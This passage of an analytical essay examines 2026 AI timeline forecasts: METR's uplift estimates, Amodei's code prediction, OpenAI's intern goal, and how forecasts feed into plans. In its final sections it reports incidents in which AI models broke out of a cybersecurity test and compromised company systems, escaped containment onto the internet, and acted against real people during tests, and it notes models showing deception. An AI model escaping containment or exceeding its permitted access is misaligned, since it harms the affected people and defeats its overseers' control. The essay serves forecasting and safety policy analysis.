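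Better software in turn requires both researchers and experiments. Cotra assumed that they matter about equally and that AI does not add computing power for experiments. In the simplest model, researchers must then speed up by the square of the gain in software:

researcher uplift = (2A − 1)²

With A = 2, this gives 9x, the top of Cotra's range of 4x to 9x. But METR did not attribute all the acceleration to AI. The table assumes that AI accounts for 80% of it on a logarithmic scale, which reduces METR's central estimate from 2x to about 1.7x.

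| Acceleration of AI progress | Part due to AI | Researcher uplift | Compared with the milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x, METR's low figure | 1.23x | 2.2x | Between March and June |
| 2x, its central estimate | 1.74x | 6.2x | Slightly past September |
| 3x, its high figure | 2.41x | 15x | Far past September |

The central estimate suggests that Anthropic had passed the September milestone by October, while the low estimate suggests that it was several months behind. METR said that neither would surprise it, so its assessment doesn't show whether uplift was on schedule.

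Cotra argued that the real uplift was probably higher than this calculation gives. As research speeds up, people use up the easy ideas sooner and each further improvement takes more work, so uplift must keep rising to hold progress at its new speed. Cotra guessed that uplift was now about 10x, and noted that this was close to the 12x that staff reported informally. The 10x guess also agrees with Greenblatt's 2025 estimate that engineers who worked 10x faster would speed up AI progress by about 70%.

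This agreement should not add much confidence. The staff figure has all the problems of earlier surveys, and the two calculations rest on similar assumptions about how much research depends on experiments. If researchers matter more than Cotra assumed, a smaller uplift would explain the same acceleration.

The larger puzzle is why uplift and task length gave such different results. In Greenblatt's timeline, AI reaches 5x uplift when it can do tasks that take many months. In November 2026 it could do tasks of about a day or two, but uplift may already have been above 5x. METR's central estimate of uplift may be too high. Or AI may be able to speed up research a great deal by doing many short tasks that people assign and check. In that case, Greenblatt's timeline required longer tasks than necessary, and AI's failure to reach that length is weaker evidence against an early date than it first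 appears.

### Which parts of powerful AI existed

AI had made its clearest gains in mathematics. Amodei's essay listed proving unsolved mathematical theorems among the abilities of powerful AI. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof on 20 November 2026. A computer can check every step, and the maintainers of the checking software certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

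The proof meets one clause of Amodei's description, and the problem is one of the most famous available. But Alpöge guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end, so the proof does not show that AI could have done the whole project alone. Powerful AI would also have to excel in most other fields. Mathematics, like rewriting software, suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the result.

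*Hurtling through 2026* also correctly predicted that AI would solve the hardest Olympiad problem. In July, AFP reported that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had scored full marks at that year's contest, which required solving every problem. AI therefore met or exceeded expectations in mathematics, although it had fallen short of them in general engineering.

AI did not yet have any of the three broader abilities that would keep the prediction from clearly failing under Greenblatt's rule. On AI R&D automation, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life" that this could come soon. The timeline required AI to do research engineering with little or no human help by the end of December, which this finding makes very unlikely.

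The other two abilities concern remote work in science and in white-collar jobs. An AI that fails half of the well-specified tasks that take about 27 hours would still need people to plan and correct its work.

Anthropic also reported in September that, by its own classification, Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work, so Claude did not yet lead most of it (Campbell, 2026). Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Even this fast projection is about ten months behind Greenblatt's timeline, which has AI automating all of the research in February 2027.

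### Who changed their forecasts

In spring 2026, Greenblatt raised his probability of full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, a Bayes factor of about 2.3. He had underestimated how soon AI could complete very large software projects whose results are easy to check.

According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had also expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, whereas METR's figures imply about 1.7x. By the formula above, Greenblatt's range corresponds to a researcher uplift of 1.7x to 2.6x, compared with 6.2x. This error was larger than the one in his forecast of task lengths, which was nearly right.

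Greenblatt moved his dates earlier, as he had said he would if progress fell between his forecast and the milestones. But he had not said what either side should do if task lengths matched his forecast while uplift matched the timeline. From the same evidence, someone who trusts task lengths more could think Anthropic's date was far too early, while someone who trusts METR's estimate of acceleration more could think it was only slightly early.

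Other forecasters reacted mainly to the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano said AI could take control from people within six to twelve months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030.

Mowshowitz thought these changes were in the right direction but late. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. People who changed their minds only in November had therefore given the company's own reports too little weight. He also worried that some people were overreacting, and put the chance that AI would be able to take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

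There was a reasonable case for waiting, because Anthropic's staff surveys had given high figures for a year and METR had found good reasons to distrust them. An outside estimate deserves more weight than a company's own, even when the numbers are similar, because the company may benefit from seeming to progress quickly. The redactions reduce this advantage but don't remove it, since METR's staff had seen the evidence and could have reported a lower figure.

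### What Anthropic said in the autumn

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was treating faster AI research as a present risk. Its July safety policy describes a threshold at which AI has dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets this threshold when progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its IPO documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

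Anthropic had been less certain in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared two versions of the company's risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

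The difference matters because a company that expects powerful AI soon may have to act when its models cross such a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

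Amodei's January essay had already allowed for later dates. In September, he argued that AI was increasingly building its own successors and called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* repeats his call and notes that the company's figures would probably change if developers coordinated to slow down.

### What remains undecided before July 2027

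AI progress has already fallen behind the smooth path that Greenblatt derived from Anthropic's date. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach about 112 hours on METR's tasks by the deadline at the start of July 2027. That is equivalent to between 37 and 56 hours on the milestones' measure, which would still be short of the task length set for June 2026.

Powerful AI could therefore arrive on time only if progress soon becomes much faster. Cotra thought that a simple extrapolation of the acceleration implied superintelligence within a year, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further. But a year from November 2026 ends four months after the deadline. The extrapolation also assumes that better AI keeps speeding up research, which produces still better AI, and METR's estimate for a single year is too imprecise to show whether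 gains are compounding in this way.

A deliberate slowdown would make the result harder to interpret. Lifland and colleagues assumed no substantial slowdown in their forecasts for 2027, but Anthropic stated no such condition in its 2025 prediction. If companies or governments slow development before July, Anthropic's prediction could fail without showing how soon powerful AI would otherwise have arrived. Forecasters would then have to rely more on evidence from before the slowdown.

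## Two forecasts that companies made about their own research

Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI can't be proven wrong before July 2027, but AI companies have made narrower claims about their own work whose deadlines have already passed. In March 2025 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, forecast how soon AI would write almost all code. In October 2025 OpenAI set dates by which it wanted AI to do the work of a research intern and then a full researcher. In both cases the company held most of the evidence and later declared success.

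### What Amodei said about code

On 10 March 2025 Amodei answered questions at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank in the United States. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said of a world in which AI writes 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. The first forecast was for June to September 2025 and the second was for March 2026.

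Only the first claim can clearly turn out false, because the second says "may", which is compatible with almost any result. Amodei gave no probability for either, although earlier in the conversation he had given a 70–80% chance that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years. He was talking about jobs, and he added that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure, so he was not predicting that companies would need 90% fewer programmers.

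He also didn't specify whose code he meant. The broadest reading is all code. In autumn 2025 the news site The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20–25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but both figures are so far below 90% that the prediction would be wrong on this reading even if the estimates had large errors.

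Greenblatt read the prediction as covering only Anthropic, which was more favourable to Amodei. He investigated this version in October 2025 in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, using private conversations with Anthropic employees and Amodei's public remarks. Whether the prediction had come true depended on which lines of code he counted.

| Code at Anthropic, October 2025 | Greenblatt's estimate of AI's share |
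|---|---|
| Lines merged into the shared codebase, whole company | About 50% |
| Merged lines, in a minority of teams | About 90% |
| All code that was at all useful, including scripts that people run once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% |

Greenblatt concluded that the prediction had failed, because people who ask how much code an engineer writes usually mean merged code. Amodei disagreed. In an interview with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, he called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether AI was writing 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said that it was on many teams, but "not uniformly". Journalists repeated the "absolutely true" answer. Greenblatt was more troubled by Amodei's defense of the prediction than by the missed date, and worried that Anthropic would be equally slow to admit an error about powerful AI.

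Amodei's missed forecast is modest evidence against his judgement. Redwood Research took his words to mean about a 65% chance that the forecast would come true within six months, which leaves about 35% for a miss. Greenblatt guessed that his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit. One bit is a Bayes factor of 2, which corresponds to giving a miss a 70% chance. Even for a critic who was certain of a miss, the factor would have been only 1/0.35, or about 2.9.

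### The share Anthropic has reported since

In *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, Nolan (January 2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had not written any code for more than two months. But Cherny builds Anthropic's coding tool, so he is not a typical engineer.

Greenblatt had asked Anthropic to publish the company-wide share of its code that Claude wrote and explain what that share counted, and the company later did so. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but their figure included scripts and experimental code.

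Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative. Its records miss some of Claude's lines, and the remainder includes lines that other software generated automatically. Suppose that Claude wrote 82 of every 100 merged lines, other software generated ten and people typed eight. Claude would then have written 82 of the 90 lines written by either Claude or a person, or 91%. So the 90% prediction may have come true for merged code by May 2026, about eight months after the deadline, though Anthropic's published figure does not establish this. In 2025, Greenblatt had guessed that the prediction would come true nine to 15 months after the original statement, between December 2025 and June 2026.

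### How 90% of the lines can add little output

Greenblatt thought that even a true 90% share would probably make Anthropic's engineers less than twice as productive. This surprised one reader, who expected at least a fourfold gain if the engineers still checked what they merged and the quality of the code had not collapsed.

A simple example shows how the gain can be small without any loss of quality. Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week, spends 16 of them writing 1,000 lines of code and spends the other 24 on design, testing and meetings. With AI, the engineer types only 100 of the 1,000 lines, which takes 1.6 hours. Instructing the AI and correcting its 900 lines takes another 6.4 hours. The same week's work now takes

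24 + 1.6 + 6.4 = 32 hours

The engineer is now 40/32, or 1.25, times as fast. Even if the AI's 900 lines took no human time, the work would still take 25.6 hours, so the engineer would be only 1.56 times as fast.

Extra code of little value can also raise AI's share, which was Greenblatt's own explanation. Suppose another engineer still types 1,000 lines a week while AI adds 9,000. The engineer merges 1,000 of the AI's lines, each worth a tenth as much as a typed line. The other 8,000 are each worth a hundredth as much as a typed line, and the engineer throws them away after one use. AI has written 90% of all the lines and 50% of the merged ones, but its code is worth only 100 + 80 = 180 typed lines, so output has risen by 18%.

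Amodei later agreed that the share of lines was "a very weak criterion". In early 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the prediction had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. He put the overall speed-up from coding models at only 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. He described harder milestones, in which AI writes all the code, then does 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, then does all of today's tasks. Demand for engineers would fall by 90% only after that. Patel pointed out that compilers already write all the instructions that computers run, and nobody thinks they have replaced programmers.

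The prediction was therefore a poor test of when powerful AI will arrive. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2045 could easily have expected AI to write 90% of the lines by 2026. The share of lines written by AI also cannot exceed 100%, so once it is above 80%, it can grow by less than a quarter, however much AI speeds up the research.

### OpenAI's automated intern

OpenAI (2025) announced its two goals in a livestream on 28 October 2025. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said the company planned to have by September 2026 AI research interns that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a lot of computing power. By March 2028 it wanted a fully automated AI researcher that could deliver larger projects on its own. Pachocki warned that the dates might be "quite wrong", and chief executive Sam Altman recalled that OpenAI had set goals before and "missed them miserably".

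On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also published data on how its researchers used AI agents.

| Evidence from OpenAI | What it does not measure |
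|---|---|
| Agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour | Whether the agents' work succeeded or was useful |
| The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000 | What the company got for it, or what it cost OpenAI, since these are customers' prices |
| Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since January 2025 | How much of the rise came from having more computing power |
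| Agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose from January to July | Success on tasks with no clear outcome, which OpenAI left out |

The first figure, 3.1 workdays, attracted the most attention. It measures how long agents ran, counted in days of eight hours, as Mink explained in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*. It therefore equals 24.8 hours, or about one agent running day and night for every person at work. An agent that fails for eight hours adds as much to the total as one that succeeds, and a faster agent that finishes the same job in half the time adds less. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) nevertheless reported the figure as more than three days of research output for every human day, and *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) noted that it may sound as if each researcher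 had gained three colleagues.

The success rates relate more closely to the goal. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. On tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the successes over six months needed at least one human intervention. The goal concerned tasks of a few days, and agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. High-level planning remained a very small share of what agents wrote.

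The 27-hour time horizon that METR reported in November gives the claim some outside support, since it is nearly three and a half working days. If a 50% success rate is enough, AI could do an intern's work by OpenAI's definition. It probably could not if an intern has to be reliable, or has to handle the less tidy work that fills most of a researcher's week. OpenAI's definition includes no success rate, so it leaves both questions open.

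### Whether the definition came before the result

OpenAI added a task length to its definition of an intern after it set the goal but before September. In October 2025, the test was whether interns would meaningfully accelerate researchers. In March 2026, Pachocki described the intern as a system that could take on tasks "that would take a person a few days", as MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) reported.

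Pachocki added a second condition in April, in Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026). He distinguished an intern from a full researcher by how long each could work mostly autonomously and how specific its instructions had to be. An intern might test a particular idea for improving a model, but could not handle a request to "go solve alignment". The core of the definition was public five or six months before the result. During those months, "mostly autonomously" became "under human direction", which is easier to satisfy, and the definition no longer included faster research. OpenAI said, though, that its data were consistent with a widespread impression among staff that agents were meaningfully accelerating research.

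Critics objected to how much of the process OpenAI controlled. Gear Live (2026) pointed out that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. This weakens the announcement as evidence even if every number in it is correct. Suppose there was a 95% chance that OpenAI would declare success if its agents could do an intern's work, and a 60% chance if they fell somewhat short. The announcement then has a Bayes factor of 95/60, or about 1.6. Passing an outside test that capable agents pass 85% of the time and weaker ones 10% of the time would have a Bayes factor of 8.5.

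Still, outsiders learned more because OpenAI had named a date. Interviewers asked Pachocki about the goal in the spring, and he specified the task length and the kind of instructions an intern would need. In July a reporter asked again, and the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. In September the company published data that partly counted against its claim, including the frequent interventions. A company that had named no date could have kept all of this to itself. Saying nothing in September 2026 would have been awkward for OpenAI, and also informative to outsiders. Redwood Research worried that its grading of Amodei's forecast might discourage companies from making specific predictions.

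### A goal is not a forecast

Pachocki presented the dates in OpenAI's October statement as goals around which the company was organising its work, although The Information called the statement a "very specific prediction". A goal, unlike a forecast, does not indicate how likely success is. A manager may sensibly set a goal with a 30% chance of success because it makes people work harder, and missing it would not then show that the manager had misjudged anything. Altman called both dates "plausible", which is not a probability, so nobody can give either date a Brier score.

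A company can also make its goal come true by moving staff and computing power to the project or, if it falls slightly short, by choosing a definition that the existing system satisfies. Altman left the definition open for the 2028 goal. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as wanting OpenAI to build a true automated researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means". Announcing an ambitious goal may help a company attract investors and staff even if it later misses the date.

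Amodei's statement was a forecast, but some of the same problems apply because he runs one of the companies whose code it was about. Redwood Research noted that Anthropic's staff may use AI as much as possible to learn how to work with it and to test their own product. This would raise AI's share of the code without raising output much. Greenblatt also thought Amodei had an incentive to make AI progress look fast. A forecast is more informative when the forecaster can't influence the result and gains nothing from a particular answer.

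### Grading the 2028 goal from outside

OpenAI has described its automated researcher in several ways, and a single system might not fit them all. In October 2025 OpenAI said the researcher would be fully automated. In spring 2026 Pachocki spoke of a system that would solve problems in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and even economics and politics, while people set its goals, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. By September 2026 OpenAI was describing a researcher that works on deep learning and alignment under human supervision. A grader would need OpenAI to choose one version well before 2028 and to specify how long the projects are and how much help counts as supervision.

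The grader would then need to draw a random sample from projects that researchers had listed before any agent attempted them, so that the company could not present only its best results. For every project in the sample, including the failures, the grader would need a record of each human intervention. Human researchers should do some of the same projects with the same computing power, and the judges should not know who did which. The grader would also need the right to publish the evidence, since Anthropic's redactions left outsiders unable to check much of METR's assessment.

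Grading the forecast requires a separate rule for deliberate slowdowns, because if OpenAI misses the March 2028 date by choosing to wait, the miss would be little evidence of what was technically possible. According to Kahn, Pachocki wrote in September that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. But a restriction on one model may hardly slow the company's work as a whole. When OpenAI tightened its rules for its Astra model in August 2026, the computing power used for Astra-class training experiments fell by 59% in a week, but increased use of other models made up about 85% of the drop. A grader would therefore need figures for all of the company's research computing before accepting a slowdown as the reason for a miss.

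Three intermediate predictions for 2027 could show whether the 2028 goal is on course.

| Deadline | Prediction |
|---|---|
| End of March 2027 | Agents complete at least half of a random sample of well-defined three-day research tasks without any human intervention |
| End of September 2027 | Agents complete at least half of a random sample of month-long research projects, given only the aim |
| End of December 2027 | In a random sample of research decisions, judges who don't know the source prefer the agent's next step to the researcher's at least half the time |

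The first would check the claim that OpenAI has already made, so a failure would be more informative than a success.

The second prediction is the best test of the speed of progress. Suppose agents really could do three-day tasks, or 24 hours of work, in September 2026. A working month is 167 hours, which is 2.8 doublings longer. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, agents will reach month-long projects in July 2027. If it doubles every seven months, they will not reach them until about April 2028, after the date for the full researcher. If OpenAI gave this prediction a 70% chance and a sceptic gave it 15%, the Bayes factor for OpenAI's view would be 4.7 if the prediction succeeded and 0.35 if it failed.

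The third concerns the choice of what to do next, which researchers still mostly make themselves. Anthropic has already tried a version of it, using 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed its models only the work up to that point and had another copy of Claude compare their suggestions with the researcher's choice. The best model in November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The result depends heavily on which moments are chosen, so the grader would have to choose them instead of the company.

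## Turning a checked forecast into a changed plan

An outside test of OpenAI's 2028 goal would help people prepare only if they learned the result while they could still act on it. The same applies to every intermediate prediction. The tests that best distinguish between rival forecasts often come late, when little time is left to respond.

### Lead time and the value of waiting

Suppose a company fears that powerful AI will arrive in March 2027. It wants a safety measure, such as a secure computing system for its most capable models, that takes 12 months to build, so it must start by March 2026. Greenblatt's March milestones came early enough to inform that decision but barely distinguished between the rival forecasts. His June milestones would distinguish between them much better, but a company that waits for them has only nine months left and finishes three months late. If it also needs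 an 11-week study like METR's at Anthropic, starting in June, it would have about six and a half months left.

In March 2026 the company can start the whole measure, wait for the June result, or start only the slow parts, such as ordering hardware and hiring specialists. The whole measure costs $10 million, including $2 million for the slow parts, and is useful only if powerful AI arrives in March 2027. If it does, the company loses $200 million without the measure and $50 million if the measure is three months late. AI has a 70% chance of meeting the June milestone if powerful AI will arrive in March 2027, and a 5% chance if it will not. A company that waits, or starts only the slow parts, goes ahead in June only if AI meets the milestone.

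If the company gives the early date a 10% chance, the probability that AI meets the milestone is 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 11.5%. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are

waiting: 0.115 × 10 + 0.10 × 0.70 × 50 + 0.10 × 0.30 × 200 ≈ 10.7

slow parts only: 2 + 0.115 × 8 + 0.10 × 0.30 × 200 ≈ 8.9

The last term in each sum covers the case in which AI misses the milestone but powerful AI arrives anyway.

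| Chance of powerful AI in March 2027 | Start everything | Wait for June | Start the slow parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 million | $2.5 million | $3.7 million |
| 10% | $10 million | $10.7 million | $8.9 million |
| 20% | $10 million | $20.8 million | $15.4 million |

With these figures, the company should wait if it thinks the early date has less than about a 5% chance, start only the slow parts if the chance is between about 5% and 12%, and start everything if it is higher. Greenblatt's own estimate of 6% would barely justify starting the slow parts. Both thresholds would be lower if the losses were larger, or if the measure would be useful even if powerful AI came later, as better security usually is.

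A faster response would also reduce the cost of waiting. If the company could build the whole measure in nine months, waiting would cost $7.2 million at a 10% chance, less than any option in that row of the table.

Waiting is much less attractive to someone who expects a late jump in progress. Suppose AI has only a 10% chance of meeting the June milestone even if powerful AI is nine months away. If the early date also has a 10% chance of being right, waiting costs $19.1 million and starting the slow parts costs $20.4 million, because the company would usually stop work in June when it should have continued. Starting everything still costs $10 million.

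AI missed the June milestones. Under the original assumptions, this would have lowered a 10% estimate to about 3.4%, and a company that had started only the slow parts could have stopped after spending $2 million. The strongest evidence of fast progress, METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic, came in November. A 12-month response started then would finish too late if powerful AI arrived in March 2027, but in time if it arrived at the end of 2027.

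### Deciding before the result

People can respond faster if they have already decided what each result will change. Forecasters can state in advance how different results would change their beliefs, as Greenblatt did in work published through Redwood Research. This makes it harder to reinterpret the evidence afterwards, but its main weakness is that it doesn't commit anyone to act. A company could make that commitment, for example by agreeing in January to double its security staff if, by June, AI completes tasks that take people two weeks.

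An if-then commitment ties a developer's actions to what AI can do, regardless of the date. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays the model's release or stops developing it further.

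Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The commitment would apply once a model could give a malicious person without expertise a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of carrying out a catastrophic attack. The developer would then have to ensure that determined users could not get such help from the model and that terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. Nobody can safely run the full experiment, so developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these tests is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may not be dangerous either. A developer can therefore leave a buffer by requiring the safeguards when tests suggest the capability is close.

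The best argument for if-then commitments is that people can agree to one without agreeing on when the capability will arrive. Those who expect it soon can expect safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away expect to do little more than run some tests. Karnofsky's later *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes six capabilities that might warrant such commitments.

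The developer still needs forecasts under this commitment, because it has to know when to start work on the safeguards. If a model unexpectedly reaches the capability when the safeguards are still 12 months from ready, the developer must pause for that long. The pause gives it time to finish the safeguards, but doesn't delay other developers' models. Karnofsky therefore suggested that voluntary commitments could include an escape clause that lets a developer abandon them if a less careful rival is close to building a more capable model.

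Critics doubt that companies will keep commitments that conflict with their commercial interests. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that someone who wrote such a commitment in 2020 would probably have called for a pause once AI showed deceptive behaviour. Models have since shown such behaviour, and development has continued. A commenter on *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* expected companies to revise either the policy or the tests whenever a commitment interfered with a release. Karnofsky also did not expect voluntary commitments to hold against large commercial opportunities in the long run, and thought they would need the force of law.

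### Plans that allow for many dates

The philosopher Toby Ord recommends plans that make sense whether AI transforms the world soon or much later. His *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% range from three to 100 years away. Even people known for short timelines have broad distributions. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's forecast at the time implied a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later. Under that forecast, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of choosing the wrong one.

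Ord thinks the uncertainty will probably last until the events happen, when only blunt responses will be possible. A government also can't just choose the credible date it likes best. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't erupt just because experts consider that outcome credible too. Ord recommends that governments hedge by giving early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify.

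But Ord also defends projects that take years to have an effect, such as founding a research field or training students. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving sooner. That reduces the book's expected value by about 20%, so it is still worth writing if it would otherwise do at least 1.25 times as much good as the best quick project. This threshold is higher for people who share the November forecast of Lifland and colleagues, a 35–65% chance of AI that automates all white-collar work before 2028. If such AI would make a project useless, one whose benefits arrive in 2028 would have to be between 1.5 and 2.9 times as valuable as a quick one.

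The main objection, raised by a commenter in the forum discussion of *Broad Timelines*, is that preparing for early dates also helps if AI comes late, while preparing for late dates less often helps if it comes early. One reply, from *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, is that longer timelines give money, researchers and knowledge more time to grow. The effective altruism community, which tries to find the most effective ways to help others, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Ten years at those rates would multiply its resources by 2.6 to 9.3. The two arguments apply to different kinds of work. A security system built for 2027 may be obsolete by 2035, but the engineers who learned to build it will still be useful, and they may have trained others.

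A broad forecast doesn't show when to move effort from slow projects to fast ones. People who follow Ord's advice therefore still need intermediate predictions, because new evidence can make one part of the range much more likely.

### What changed plans in 2026

OpenAI's training pauses are the best-known examples of a developer changing its plans. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and compromised parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that an unreleased model called Astra, which had not taken part in the attack, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy. Eleven days later, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks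 on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's policy had committed it to a pause at this threshold. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is slightly weaker than that. It requires sufficient safeguards during development, so OpenAI has to pause only if they aren't ready. The August pause is still a good example of a company acting on something like an if-then commitment.

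It is less clear that the company would have paused without the attack. OpenAI named both the attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it also stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, though a company has an obvious interest in presenting a pause as planned. The steps OpenAI took after each event partly separate the two causes. Immediately after the attack, it stopped its advanced models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. After the finding about Astra, it began to monitor every use of that model with tools, including uses outside training and testing.

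OpenAI's September pause was a reaction to an incident, though news reports differ on which one. On 20 September, a research model exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connected the pause with the behaviour of agents on government websites, while TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's incident report linked it to the model's escape.

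The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also stopped its riskiest hacking tests after AI agents took sustained action against real people during one of them. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. The interruption made the tests safer but temporarily reduced the supply of independent evidence about what AI could do.

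| Change in 2026 | Cause |
|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts advanced models in its research clusters | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI monitors all use of Astra with tools | Evidence of Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Both, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI pauses training for 11 days | A model's escape onto the internet |
| UK institute stops its riskiest hacking tests | Agents' actions against real people |

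In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's new rules. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), OpenAI had rebuilt much of its research infrastructure after the July attack. It had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. These standards include safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had proposed requiring developers to have such documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run, though it called full safety cases an aspiration.

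Under an if-then commitment, development continues until a test detects danger, so a late or faulty test leaves people unprotected. Requiring a convincing safety case first reverses this default, so development stops if evidence of safety is missing. The protection then depends on who judges the safety case, and a company that judges its own has a reason to be lenient.

None of these decisions resulted from checking a forecast of when powerful AI would arrive, and there is no clear public example of a government or funder changing a plan for that reason. Of the cases before 2026, Anthropic's came closest. It said that several teams had to greatly increase hiring to have safeguards ready for its more dangerous future models. This shows that an if-then commitment can make a company plan ahead, but Anthropic was acting on an expectation that nobody had yet tested.

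One commentator changed his mind about policy after reviewing his forecasts, though an opinion is much easier to revise than an organisation's budget. The podcaster Rob Wiblin declined to sign a 2023 letter that called for a pause in AI development. In January 2026 he said that he would be shocked if AI fully automated AI research in 2027. By July, he explained in the podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he found this imaginable and had brought his predicted dates forward by about a year. He now thought that the benefits of slowing down would soon outweigh the drawbacks. He recorded the episode before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't explain the change.

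Incidents may change plans more readily than successful predictions do, because they leave less to argue about. If a model gets past a barrier and reaches the internet, engineers know that the barrier failed and needs repair. When a predicted milestone arrives, people only change how likely they think the forecast is, and those who started with different probabilities can still disagree about what to do.

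### Why early evidence often fails to help

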